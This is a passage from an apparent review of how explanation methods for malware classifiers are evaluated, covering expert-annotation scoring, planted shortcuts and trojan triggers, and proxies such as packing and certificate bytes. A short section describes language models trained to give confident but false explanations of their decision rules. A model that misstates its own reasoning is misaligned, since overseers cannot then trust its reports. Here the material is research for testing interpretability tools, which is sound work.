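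The same limit affects MOLOT. Its validation data contained 41,579 Python files, but the system extracted security-relevant activities from only 11,502 of them and labelled the rest benign by default. The classifier caught 90 percent of the malicious files with extracted activities, but only 79 percent of all malicious files. Anyone scoring explanations should therefore first count how much of the marked code has a corresponding feature. If three of ten malicious lines have no corresponding feature, even a perfect explanation can identify only seven.

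### From features to lines of code

Once the reference exists, the highlighted features have to be expressed in the same terms as the reference. MOLOT does this by tracking code locations from the start. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and follows each path through a file in the order the calls would run. It translates the calls into activities such as "use network module" or "access file system" and stores the file and line number of each. A text classifier then reads the resulting sequence. When the classifier labels a file malicious, SHAP switches whole activities off and on, so each attribution belongs to one activity and can be traced to a specific line.

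Other systems need more interpretation. In the sandbox records of Pirch and colleagues, the most important input might be the word "true", which means nothing on its own. So they attached each highlighted value to its argument and system call, which turns "true" or "false" into a statement such as "the connection failed".

Interpreting attributions can introduce new errors. XMAL selects an app's six most important features and translates them with a fixed set of phrases. Its phrase for the permission to send text messages is "send SMS to premium-rate numbers". For one app in the test, XMAL highlighted the right permission but described the wrong behaviour, because the app used the permission to text a download link to everyone in the victim's contacts.

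Some features have no behavioural meaning. Alharbi and Syed plan to report a file as "not interpretable" if none of its top features can be translated, and to publish how often this happens. Publishing the rate is important because leaving such files out of the average without saying so would remove many of the cases in which a classifier relied on header fields or other proxies.

### Cutting attributions into a list

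Attributions are continuous numbers, while experts usually mark a line as malicious or not. Li and Gadyatskaya point out that there is no obvious way to convert a feature importance of 0.6 into a yes or a no. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and the choice can change the score.

Suppose a file has five activities with attributions of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, −0.05 and −0.10, where positive numbers support the malicious label. A top-four rule returns the first four, including one that counts against the malicious label. The same rule restricted to positive values returns three, as does a rule that returns every positive value. A fourth rule takes the highest attributions until they reach a set share of the positive total. That total is 0.90 here, so with a 60 percent share, or 0.54, the list stops after the first activity.

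The choice should not depend on the samples used for the final test. Otherwise the researchers can keep adjusting the list until it happens to fit the experts' marks.

### Precision, recall and overlap

With both sides in the form of lists, the comparison is simple. Let $H$ be the set of highlighted items and $C$ the set that the experts marked as the cause. The three usual measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap C|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap C|}{|H \cup C|}$$

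Precision is the share of highlighted items that belong to the true cause, and recall is the share of the true cause that the explanation highlights. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of items in both the explanation and the true cause divided by the number in either, so it falls when the explanation highlights too much or too little.

If experts have marked 10 of a program's 200 activities as malicious, and four of an explanation's top five activities are among those 10, precision is 4/5, or 0.8, and recall is 4/10, or 0.4. The two sets together contain 5 + 10 − 4 = 11 different activities, so the IoU is 4/11, or about 0.36.

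A list of five cannot cover 10 activities. Even five hits would give a recall and IoU of only 0.5, so an IoU of 0.36 is better than it sounds. The result looks better still if the program had two sufficient causes. Suppose that four of the 10 activities formed a backdoor (hidden remote access for the attacker) and the other six stole passwords. If the four hits were the backdoor, the explanation found one cause completely and missed the other, which a recall of 0.4 doesn't show.

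The next step is to compare the score with chance. Five activities drawn at random from the 200 would contain an average of

$$5 \times \frac{10}{200} = 0.25$$

malicious ones. Four or more hits would occur in only about one random draw in 63,000, so this explanation has clearly found something. But if experts had marked 150 of the 200 activities, a random list would average 3.75 hits, and the same precision of 0.8 would mean very little.

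Random draws are the weakest useful baseline. Malicious activities tend to cluster, and some behaviours are common to most malware, so a simple rule that ignores the classifier, such as listing the first five activities in the file, can do much better than chance. For explanations translated into techniques, Alharbi and Syed plan to shuffle the links between features and techniques and recompute the score. This would show how much agreement arises just because certain techniques appear in many files.

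Scores also depend on the unit of comparison. If an expert marks whole blocks of code while the explanation points to single calls, recall will be low even when every call is in the right block. An average can hide a few complete failures, so it helps to report the median and the worst cases too.

### XMAL's descriptions

Wu and colleagues applied precision and recall to text. They split each description into "concepts", such as "send to remote server", and three members of the team had to agree before two concepts counted as a match. They combined precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. For an app from the Adrd family, the reference contained six concepts, and XMAL's description included five of them and no others. Its precision was 1, its recall 0.83 and its F1 score 0.91.

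The average score over all 170 apps was 0.80. The lowest family scores were 0.33 for FakeInstaller and 0.58 for SMSreg. Most samples in these families have at most two malicious behaviours, but XMAL always uses up to six features, which produced many extra concepts. The team had chosen six after trying one to ten features on 50 samples. The average score on those samples was 0.45 with one feature, 0.92 with six and 0.58 with ten.

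The study lacks a simple baseline, which would probably have scored well. According to the reference reports, 13 of the 16 families steal information and send it to a remote server. For the Adrd app, a program that ignores the app and always prints "collects information on the device and sends it to a remote server over the internet" would match three of the six concepts with no extras, for a combined score of 0.67. XMAL's 0.91 is better, but the gap between the two scores is a fairer measure of its success than 0.91 alone.

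Wu and colleagues also compared XMAL with LIME, and XMAL's features matched the reports better on average. However, the two methods explained different classifiers: XMAL's weights come from a layer inside its own network, while the team applied LIME to a separate network without that layer. For an app from the GinMaster family, LIME gave the most weight to functions that show and cancel notifications, which match nothing in the family's report. LIME may have explained its network badly, or the network may have relied on those functions.

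The team also asked people to rate how well one description per family matched the reference, and the 30 valid responses averaged 3.7 out of 5. The ratings are a useful check on the team's own matching, but they can't reveal errors in the reference because participants saw only the two texts.

### MOLOT's line-by-line test

MOLOT began as an attempt to reproduce an earlier detector, CEREBRO, whose input included the names of files and functions. Lopatkin and colleagues found that the model used these names as shortcuts. Words such as "session", "init" and "setup" were common in benign training files and pushed the verdict towards benign, while fragments such as "encrypt", "s3" and "cse" pushed it towards malicious.

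One malicious package was named tiktok_session_lite_sdk. The early model classified it as benign with a score of 0.9995, and SHAP gave the largest attribution to the word "session". After the team removed the names and retrained the model, the new model classified the same package as malicious with a score of 0.833, and the highest attributions fell on network activity. The first explanation was useful because it did not match the true cause. An explanation that highlighted "encrypt" in the name of a ransomware file could have been harder to recognise as a shortcut, because the word would have looked like a match.

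The shortcut had also made the early model look better. With names included, it reached an F1 score of 1.00 for JavaScript packages and 0.97 for Python. Without them, a comparable model reached 0.95 and 0.89, and later improvements raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.93.

To test the final system's explanations, Lopatkin and colleagues used 344 files from malicious packages in which an expert had marked the lines with the core malicious behaviour. For each activity, they subtracted its SHAP value for the benign label from its value for the malicious label:

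$$s_i = \phi_i^{\text{malicious}} - \phi_i^{\text{benign}}$$

They then compared four rules for turning these numbers into a list. The paper describes the results in words and gives no precision, recall or IoU figures for any rule.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Length of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top *k* activities | Reduced | Highest | Always *k* |
| Top *k* with positive values only | Better at every *k* | Slightly lower | One or two in simple cases, at most *k* |
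| All positive values | Not described | Highest | Sometimes dozens |
| Highest values up to a share of the positive total | Highest | Lower | Often one |

The team chose the second rule as a practical compromise for analysts. The paper reports the highest recall for both the first and the third rule, and it isn't possible to tell which claim is right without the figures.

The test's only overlap figure compares the expert's lines with the complete list of activities that MOLOT extracted from a file, without using SHAP. The overlap averaged 0.75, with a median of 0.93. Following the call graph and listing every activity found there was therefore enough to locate most of the malicious code. Lopatkin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe SHAP's role as shortening the list.

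It also makes high precision easy to achieve. IoU cannot exceed precision, because the union of two sets is at least as large as either set. If the reported overlap is IoU, as elsewhere in the test, then in half of the files at least 93 percent of the extracted lines were malicious. Activities picked at random from those files would have about the same precision. The expert-marked files are therefore a weak test of whether SHAP can separate malicious activities from harmless ones. A comparison with random lists of the same length would have shown how much SHAP contributed.

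The team also observed that most malicious packages put their harmful code at the very beginning of a file. A second baseline could therefore be a rule that returns the first few activities, which might have done as well as SHAP. Files with a small malicious addition inside a large legitimate program would be a harder test and would more closely resemble an attack on an established package.

The test also covered only malicious files. In a two-month trial, MOLOT scanned 2,672 packages requested by a company's developers and flagged about 9 percent of them, all of which security experts found to be benign. Explanations for these packages could only have pointed to harmless code, a problem that scores on malicious files do not measure. A fuller evaluation would include false alarms and measure whether the explanations helped analysts recognise them.

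### When the annotations are also an input

Baral and colleagues report some of the highest agreement between a malware classifier and expert annotations. Their system sorts Windows malware into 43 families. It first finds calls to sensitive Windows functions, such as those that write to the registry, then traces the code backwards from each call to recover the steps that lead to it, which together form one "behaviour". The rules described earlier give every behaviour a threat score between 0 and 1, and those scoring above a threshold count as malicious.

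To test whether the classifier attends to the right code, the team ranked each sample's behaviours by their contribution to the verdict and calculated

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|B_{GT} \cap B_{TopK}|}{|B_{GT}|}$$

Here $B_{GT}$ is the set of malicious behaviours and $B_{TopK}$ is the set of the $K$ highest-ranked behaviours, so coverage is the same as recall. On ten samples from nine families, coverage ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 and averaged 0.92.

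These figures are hard to interpret without knowing $K$ and the number of behaviours in each sample. A random ranking of a sample's $N$ behaviours achieves an average coverage of $K/N$, which is 0.83 for a list of ten from a sample with 12. Baral and colleagues do not state $K$ for these results. Their two detailed examples show ten behaviours each, but at least some lists must have been longer, because two other samples have a coverage of 0.85 and no fraction with ten or fewer hits rounds to that number. They also do not report precision, which would show whether the lists contained many harmless behaviours.

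A more serious problem is that the classifier receives the threat scores as input. They enter the calculation in several places. The system attaches a score to the numerical description of each block of code, then enlarges the description of each behaviour in proportion to its score. During training, the network also has to predict which behaviours are malicious, and the correct answers come from the same scores. Finally, the network combines the behaviours into a single summary of the program, giving behaviour $t$ the weight

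$$w_t = \frac{S_t}{\sum_{j} S_j}$$

where $S_t$ is its threat score. A behaviour with a score of 0.9 therefore counts nine times as much in the summary as one with a score of 0.1, whatever the network has learned about either. One with a score of zero can affect the summary only through its influence on other behaviours.

Coverage is therefore not an independent test, because the threat scores both determine which behaviours count as malicious and raise those behaviours in the ranking. If the ten test samples got their labels from the usual threshold, ranking the behaviours by threat score, without the classifier, would give a coverage of 1.00 whenever the list is long enough to hold all the malicious ones. High coverage confirms that the network uses the scores, but it doesn't show that the network would have found the malicious code without them.

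The examples have a similar weakness. For a sample of the Mydoom worm, the ten highest-ranked behaviours involve writing files and sending data over the network. Mydoom does both, but so do ordinary programs. The team had also removed generic and ambiguous categories from the list beforehand, so it was almost certain to look plausible.

The team could run an independent version of the test by training the same network without threat scores and measuring how far coverage falls. They could also keep the network as it is and give it shuffled scores. If the ranking followed the shuffled scores, it would reflect the scores and not the code. In either case, analysts should supply the answers by marking the ten samples without seeing the rules or the classifier's ranking.

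## Testing explanation methods on causes planted in advance

When an explanation misses the code that experts marked, either the explanation or the classifier may be at fault. Experimenters can find out which by planting the cause. They choose the rule that decides the labels, train a classifier on the labelled data and confirm that it learned the rule. A faithful explanation must then identify the features in the rule.

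*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes planted shortcuts as useful because they provide a controlled answer about what a model relies on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses artificial images of simple shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class for the same reason.

### A worked example with four features

Suppose an experimenter generates a table of 6,000 imaginary programs with four yes-or-no features: whether a program encrypts documents, deletes backups, lacks debug information and contacts a web server. The planted rule is that a program is malicious if it both encrypts documents and deletes backups.

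The experimenter then adds a proxy of chosen strength by making missing debug information match the malicious label in 90 percent of the programs. The experimenter also tosses a coin for each program to decide whether it contacts a server.

| Encrypts documents | Deletes backups | Label | Programs | Programs without debug information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Malicious | 3,000 | 2,700 |
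| Yes | No | Benign | 1,000 | 100 |
| No | Yes | Benign | 1,000 | 100 |
| No | No | Benign | 1,000 | 100 |

The next step is to train two decision trees, which classify programs by a series of yes-or-no checks. The small tree can make only one check. It uses debug information because that gives the right label for 5,400 of the 6,000 programs, or 90 percent, while encryption or backup deletion alone gives it for 5,000, or 83 percent. The large tree can make three checks, which is enough to learn the whole rule and label every program correctly.

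If the proxy had matched only 80 percent of the labels, the small tree would have used encryption or backup deletion instead. How much a model relies on a proxy depends on the model and on how often the proxy matches the label, so it is useful to test several match rates. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests three on pictures of clothing in ten classes, where a coloured patch, a background or a tint matches the class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95.

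Before applying any explanation method, the experimenter has to verify what each tree relies on. To do this, the experimenter makes another 1,000 programs in which a coin toss decides whether debug information is missing, so the rule and the proxy disagree in about half of them. New programs with the same 90 percent match between the two are not enough, because the small tree scores fairly well on them.

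| Test programs | Accuracy of small tree | Accuracy of large tree |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 90% | 100% |
| Rule and proxy agree | 100% | 100% |
| Rule and proxy disagree | 0% | 100% |

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) introduced another check, the "spurious score", in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. It is the share of inputs that switch to the proxy's class when the experimenter adds the proxy to them. If the experimenter removes the debug information from programs that the small tree classifies as benign, the tree reclassifies all of them as malicious, so its score is 1. The large tree's score is 0. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a signal if its score was above 0.85 and as not relying on it if its score was below 0.1.

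The experimenter runs the explanation method only after that. Consider a program that encrypts documents, deletes backups, lacks debug information and contacts no server. A faithful explanation of the small tree attributes its output entirely to the missing debug information, while a faithful explanation of the large tree divides the attribution between encryption and backup deletion. These explanations have no feature in common, even though the program and the true cause of its label are the same.

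Suppose the method returns the same attributions for both trees: 0.30 for encryption, 0.25 for backup deletion, 0.40 for debug information and 0.05 for server contact. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, score such results by the share of attribution that falls on the planted features $F$. If $s_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and there are $D$ features, this share is

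$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

The explanation method scores 0.40 for the small tree and 0.55 for the large one, while a perfect explanation would score 1. Spreading the credit evenly over all four features would score 0.25 and 0.50, so the method is barely better than an even spread for the large tree.

Another way to score a ranking is by its precision, the fraction of its top k features that are in the rule, where k is the number of features in the rule. For the small tree, the top feature is the correct one, so the precision is 1. For the large tree, the top two features are debug information and encryption, only one of which is in the rule, so the precision is 0.5, the average for a random ranking. Testing only the small tree would have missed this error.

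### Making sure that the classifier learned the planted cause

A classifier may not use a proxy even when the proxy matches every label. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which the background of each photograph perfectly predicted whether it showed a dog or a bird. A model could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, although the test's designers had assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background.

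Zhou and colleagues solved this by weakening the original evidence. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a mark, such as a watermark, according to the new label. In a two-class task, a model that ignores the mark can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the original image gives no information about the label, so a model with 95 percent accuracy must rely on the mark. The same method would work for malware if an experimenter shuffled the labels of real files and then wrote a rare header value into every file now labelled malicious. The labels would no longer reflect what the programs do, so this version would test only whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier.

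A model can also use the absence of a mark as evidence. If one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has it at the bottom, a model can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both places as correct. An experimenter who adds a text string to benign programs would also have to accept an explanation that attributes a malicious program's classification to the string's absence.

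Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept most of the original data intact in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They added 20 percent more examples, containing invented marker words, to sets of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In one version, each added text contained two markers, and their order decided the label. Networks trained on the enlarged data correctly labelled at least 99.7 percent of new texts with markers, while networks trained on the original data scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. The gap shows that the first networks had learned the markers and that nothing else in those texts predicted the label. The design would suit classifiers like the one Chen and colleagues tested, because records of API calls are also sequences.

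Another option is to build the model by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pair artificial datasets with networks whose calculations they specify themselves, so they know exactly how each feature affects the output. They point out that an imperfect model may not follow the rule used to generate its training data. Hand-built models avoid this problem, but testing on them gives weaker evidence of how an explanation method will perform on a trained classifier.

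### Older results on images and text

The best-known tests with planted causes date from 2021 to 2023 and used image and text networks that are now old. They still matter because malware researchers use some of the same explanation methods. For example, *AdaFedXplain* uses SHAP in its ransomware detector.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers to separate pairs of similar bird species after shuffling the labels and altering the images of one class. The alterations were watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or colour. Seventy percent of the classifiers exceeded 95 percent accuracy, so they must have relied on the alteration. None of the five explanation methods consistently placed most of its attribution on the alteration. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent of its attribution in the altered areas, which covered 40 percent of the image.

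The methods also responded poorly to changes in reliance. As a classifier became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the alteration, but only SHAP's attributions for watermarks rose consistently. Two newer methods have done better on similar tests, though their own developers ran those tests. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that its highlights moved into a planted patch as the patch became more common in the training images. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted coloured blocks at rates from 0 to 100 percent. As the classifiers came to rely on the blocks, the method's attributions to real concepts fell, and these attributions correlated with accuracy on clean images (0.82 and 0.85 on two datasets).

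Small technical choices can also change the result. Bastings and colleagues found that some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even when a single marker word decided the label. A version that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT, an early language model. An evaluation of LIME or gradients therefore applies only to the settings tested.

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether an engineer who doesn't know about a proxy could discover it from explanations. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each case they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class, and used the spurious score to confirm that the classifier relied on it.

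For the classifiers that relied on the tag, each attribution map was scored on its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. The four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays, so they could confirm a visible signal that the engineer already suspected, but none reliably revealed the blur.

The explanation methods also produced false positives. When images contained the tag but the classifier ignored it, the maps for the hand X-rays still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the ideal map. For the dog photographs, the simplest gradient method scored higher when the classifier ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). Highlights on a tag were therefore weak evidence that the classifier used it.

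An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may examine only images without it. On such images, three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the classifiers with and without the planted reliance on the tag. But a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and an engineer normally has no sound classifier for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating for classifiers that relied on a planted signal was 4. With attribution maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about such signals. The only group that rejected these classifiers had been warned and given explanations from TCAV, a different method that measures reliance on concepts the user names in advance. Its median rating was 2.

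The team concluded that explanations can expose a planted signal if it is visible and the user already knows what to look for. The signal may be a little easier to spot in a malware feature table, which lists unexpected features, such as missing debug information, by name. The analyst must still recognise the feature as a proxy, and the file under examination must have it.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 "trojans" in an image classifier. A trojan here (unlike in malware research) is a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong label that the experimenter chooses. For example, a smiley-face patch made the classifier label almost any image as a bullfrog. Four trojans used patches as triggers, four used an artistic style and four used ordinary objects, such as a fork.

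The team tested 16 attribution tools on the patch trojans only, using 100 images for each of two networks. They measured how well each attribution map matched the position of the patch and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which finds outlines in the image without using the classifier. An explanation method that can't beat this baseline has added little. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and four others beat it modestly on average. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since a map that highlights only the centre of the patch would score poorly but still be useful to a person.

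### Planted rules in tables and language models

SHAP has done much better on tables than on images. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on models that add up separate contributions from small groups of features, so the correct attributions can be worked out from each model's formula. On three real tables about housing, criminal justice and credit, SHAP's error never exceeded 0.003, where 0 means the attributions are in exactly the right proportions. LIME's error ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

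These conditions favoured SHAP. When the team generated 2,000 artificial models, the errors of all five methods grew as more features interacted. Malware labels often depend on interactions, as in the worked example, where encryption matters only together with backup deletion.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, by training 720 copies of it to answer yes-or-no questions about cars, films or policy violations. Each question lists ten fields, and a hidden decision tree uses between one and four of them to determine the answer. For example, one policy rule depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on and the estimated risk. The team kept only models that answered correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

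Some models also learned to state the true rule, some learned to give a confident but false explanation based on other fields, and the rest received no training in explanation. A stronger language model then tried to infer the rule from ten questions and their answers, in some cases with the output of one interpretability tool. Another model applied the inferred rule to new questions. The table shows how often these predictions matched the trained model's answers.

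| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attributions | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Gradient attributions and RelP, a related method, helped by about three to six percentage points. Other tools that read the models' internal states gave no reliable benefit. The gains also look less impressive compared with the result of a simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combined their votes. It reached 77.1 percent for the models without explanation training, although it had the advantage of searching only trees, the correct form of rule.

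Attribution was more useful for finding the right fields, which is closer to what a malware analyst does. For the models without explanation training, the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule rose from 62 percent with examples alone to 78 percent with RelP. For rules with four fields, it rose from 34 to 57 percent, which still leaves many errors.

Zhong and colleagues knew every rule, so they could also find out why some tools failed. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from the field's identity and how much from its role in the rule. For the logit lens, which translates a model's internal states into words, identity explained 47 percent of the variation and role added only 2 percent. For RelP, identity explained 3 percent and role added 56 percent. A malware explanation would have the same fault as the logit lens if it gave encryption functions a high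 score for every classifier.

### Generated malware and hand-tagged samples

Experimenters can also plant the cause in the malware itself. In *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention*, Ipek and Sen (2025) tested their system XAIDroid partly on apps from Mystique, a program that generates Android malware by combining features of real attacks. Mystique's records show which classes (units of code containing several methods, or functions) are malicious. Ipek and Sen tagged the individual methods by hand, and did the same for 105 real samples, 15 from each of seven malware variants.

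XAIDroid represents an app as a graph of its calls to sensitive Android functions and classifies it with two neural networks. Both use attention, learned weights that determine how much each part of the graph contributes to the calculation. XAIDroid adds up these weights for each method in the app's code and flags the method as malicious if its share of the total exceeds a threshold in both networks.

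Across all nine variants, XAIDroid found an average of 97 percent of the malicious methods, with an average F1 score of 93 percent. The real samples were not clearly harder than the generated ones. Average recall was lower on the seven real variants than on the two generated ones (96.7 versus 99.0 percent), but the average F1 score was higher (93.5 versus 90.9 percent).

This agreement is encouraging, but every test variant also appeared in the training data, so neither figure measures how well XAIDroid would do on unfamiliar malware. Ipek and Sen also chose the threshold for flagging methods, 0.0001, by comparing results on the tagged samples. The average graph has 84 calls, so an equal share of attention would be about 0.012 per call, 120 times the threshold. A rule that flags every method with a sensitive call might therefore do nearly as well, but they don't report that comparison.

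The results also don't apply to LIME or SHAP, because XAIDroid uses the classifier's own attention instead of a post hoc explanation. Attention also may not reflect what a classifier relies on. Zhou and colleagues labelled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Their network reached over 97 percent accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. XAIDroid's networks have a different design, but Ipek and Sen did not check whether removing the highlighted code changed the classification.

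Planting the malicious code shows where the true cause is, but not whether the classifier uses it. The recorded location can also be wrong. Ipek and Sen found malicious behaviour in some classes that were marked harmless in the Mystique records, and had to correct the records.

### Insertion traces and easy cases

Planting a cause can leave traces that a classifier learns instead of the cause itself. A tool that inserts code into a program might also add a section to the file or leave a wrong checksum. If every malicious file in the experiment has the same wrong checksum, the classifier may rely on that and ignore the inserted code. An explanation that highlights the checksum would be faithful to the classifier but score zero. High accuracy on new planted files wouldn't expose the problem, because those files would contain the same trace.

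The remedy is to put the trace in both classes. Bastings and colleagues inserted one of their paired markers into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that an unfamiliar word alone did not predict the label. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their patches to stop the network from learning sharp edges as the trigger. For malware, an experimenter could use the same tool to insert harmless code of the same length into the benign files. Ipek and Sen describe a broader version of the problem in Mystique, which generates apps with very similar code. A detector trained and tested on these apps could benefit from that similarity without learning to recognise malicious behaviour in general.

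Planted causes are also simpler than most real ones. A real ransomware attack may involve hundreds of calls spread across a program, while the planted rule in the worked example uses two cells of a table. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that trojans create unusually strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than ordinary faults. More natural planted causes are harder to verify. Their patch triggers worked in 92 to 98 percent of images, but ordinary objects used as triggers worked in only 31 to 43 percent, well below the 85 percent that Adebayo and colleagues required as proof that a model relied on the planted cause.

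Carmichael and Scheirer reply that if a method explains simple, transparent models badly, we should not expect it to explain complicated ones well. Zhong and colleagues make the same argument for their decision trees, and *AttributionLab* (2023) defends artificial tests as laboratory checks to run before a method is used.

This reply is convincing only when the planted case is easier for the method being tested. A blurred background is simple to describe but covers much of an image, so a method that fails to find it might still find a single suspicious function call. SHAP's results also differed greatly between images and tables. Casper and colleagues are unsure how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. A method that passes an easy test may also fail a harder one.

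The most relevant test for a malware classifier uses the same kind of model and features. Zhou and colleagues recommend such a "dry run" before interpreting the real model. An analyst who plans to use SHAP on a ransomware detector could train a second detector of the same design on the same feature table, plant a proxy such as missing debug information, and check that SHAP finds it. If sharing the real data is a problem, *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) shows how to generate artificial tables that resemble real ones. The planted feature should have no exact duplicate, since the classifier could then use either copy and the right explanation would again be uncertain.

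## When the classifier itself relies on a correlated proxy

Ordinary malware collections contain accidental proxies because researchers get malicious and benign programs from different places and handle them differently. A classifier can learn any resulting difference, and a faithful explanation reveals this fault by naming the proxy, as SHAP did for the file names in Lopatkin and colleagues' detector. The cryptography and HTTP calls in Chen and colleagues' study may also have been accidental proxies.

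### How data collection creates proxies

Packing is the best-studied example. Aghakhani and colleagues built a "wild" dataset of real-world Windows programs, containing 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed benign ones and 4,396 unpacked benign ones. It has no unpacked malware because the team discarded all 5,752 malicious programs that their tools had classed as unpacked, after checking 20 by hand and finding unpacking code in 18.

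The team then trained a classifier only on unpacked benign programs and packed malware. It wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of new unpacked benign programs, but 23.4 percent of packed benign ones. Adding packed benign programs doesn't solve the problem if the two classes use different packers. In another experiment, the team packed the benign training programs with four packers and the malicious ones with five others, then swapped the two sets of packers for the test. Accuracy never exceeded 12.6 percent, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packers. The wild dataset has a similar imbalance, since signs of 13 packers appear only in its malware.

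Other differences arise in the same way. Established software companies usually sign their programs, so digital certificate data is more common in the benign class. If the malware is several years older than the benign software, traces of old compilers can separate the two. If researchers run malware on one computer and benign programs on another, the records will differ even where the programs behave alike.

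*Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026) provides an extreme case. Its dataset contained synthetic versions of 12 types of malware with the harmful code removed, plus two classes of benign programs. A network given the unpacked files as images still told all 14 classes apart perfectly, so it must have used something other than the harmful code. The dataset also had no debug sections, because early tests had shown that networks concentrated on them.

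### Six mixes of packed and unpacked programs

Mohammed and Zhang used the wild dataset to study how the balance of packed and unpacked programs affects what a classifier learns. They made six mixes of about 8,792 programs each. Half of each mix was packed malware, and the packed share of the benign half rose from zero to 100 percent across the six mixes.

For each mix, they drew five samples of programs and trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, on each sample. Every network reached at least 90 percent accuracy. The input had 56,526 static features after they removed a few columns, such as "malicious_vt" and "benign_vt", that could have revealed the label.

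They explained the networks with TRUSTEE, a tool for network traffic classifiers that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues introduced in *AI/ML for Network Security* (2022). TRUSTEE produces a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the classifier. It trains many small decision trees to reproduce the classifier's answers instead of the original labels, then keeps the tree that agrees most often with the other good candidates. Unlike a LIME explanation, this tree is meant to describe the whole classifier. Each feature in the tree gets an importance score, and the scores add up to 1.

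Mohammed and Zhang did the last step by hand. For each important feature, they found the corresponding bytes in example files, examined the surrounding bytes and counted how many programs of each kind contained the feature. They then judged, with help from security experts, whether the feature reflected program behaviour.

| Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Most important features |
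|---|---|---|---|
| 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | The string "QQSV" in four of five runs |
| 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes in four runs, "://www" in one |
| 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes and text fragments |

### From QQSV to four push instructions

"QQSV" looks like a word or an abbreviation, but no programmer wrote it. The string features come from a tool that lists every run of at least four printable characters in a file, including runs that occur by accident. Mohammed and Zhang found these four characters in the section that holds a program's code. In hexadecimal notation, Q is the byte 51, S is 53 and V is 56. A processor reads the four bytes as

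push ecx; push ecx; push ebx; push esi

Each instruction copies the contents of a register, a small store inside the processor, to a part of memory called the stack. Compilers often put such instructions at the start of a function. The files with this string also had a Rich header, a record that Microsoft's build tools add, so Mohammed and Zhang concluded that the string was a trace of the compiler.

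Packing hides the code, so the four letters usually don't appear in the file on disk. In this mix, the string therefore marked unpacked programs, all of which were benign. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs and in 339 to 373 of the malicious ones, depending on the run. A rule that labelled files benign if they contained the string and malicious otherwise would have been right about 80 percent of the time. The networks exceeded 90 percent, so they must also have used other features.

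The wild dataset has only 4,396 unpacked benign programs, so all five runs used the same benign half, which makes them weaker confirmation than they seem. In the one run where QQSV did not come first, the top feature was the instruction sequence "inc, add, inc, add", which alone would have been right about 82 percent of the time. When two features are this close in accuracy, chance may decide which one a tree puts first.

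### The shift to certificate bytes

Once a fifth of the benign programs were packed, six-byte sequences from the digital signature at the end of the file replaced QQSV as the most important features. Companies normally sign a program after packing it, so packing doesn't hide the signature.

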